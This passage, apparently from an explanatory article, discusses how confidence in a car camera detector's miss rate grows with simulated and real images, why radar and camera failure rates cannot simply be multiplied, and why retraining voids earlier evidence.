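For a target of 5%, 50 such images raise the confidence from 90% to 93.2%. If the target is 4.2%, the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many images the detector gets right, because the true rate might be barely above the target. After 300 real images without a miss, the rule of three alone excludes rates above 1% at 95% confidence. A bound of 4.2% from simulation is therefore most useful early, when the makers have few real images.

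The miss rate that the detector must achieve depends on the rest of the car. If a radar can also trigger the brakes, the camera can have a higher miss rate, but the makers can't simply multiply the two rates because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a difficult situation is likely to make both systems fail. They also say that the assumptions of independent demands and an unchanging operational distribution still need justification. They limit their argument to networks that do not change during operation. If the makers retrain the detector, its earlier successes on the road are no longer direct evidence about the new version.
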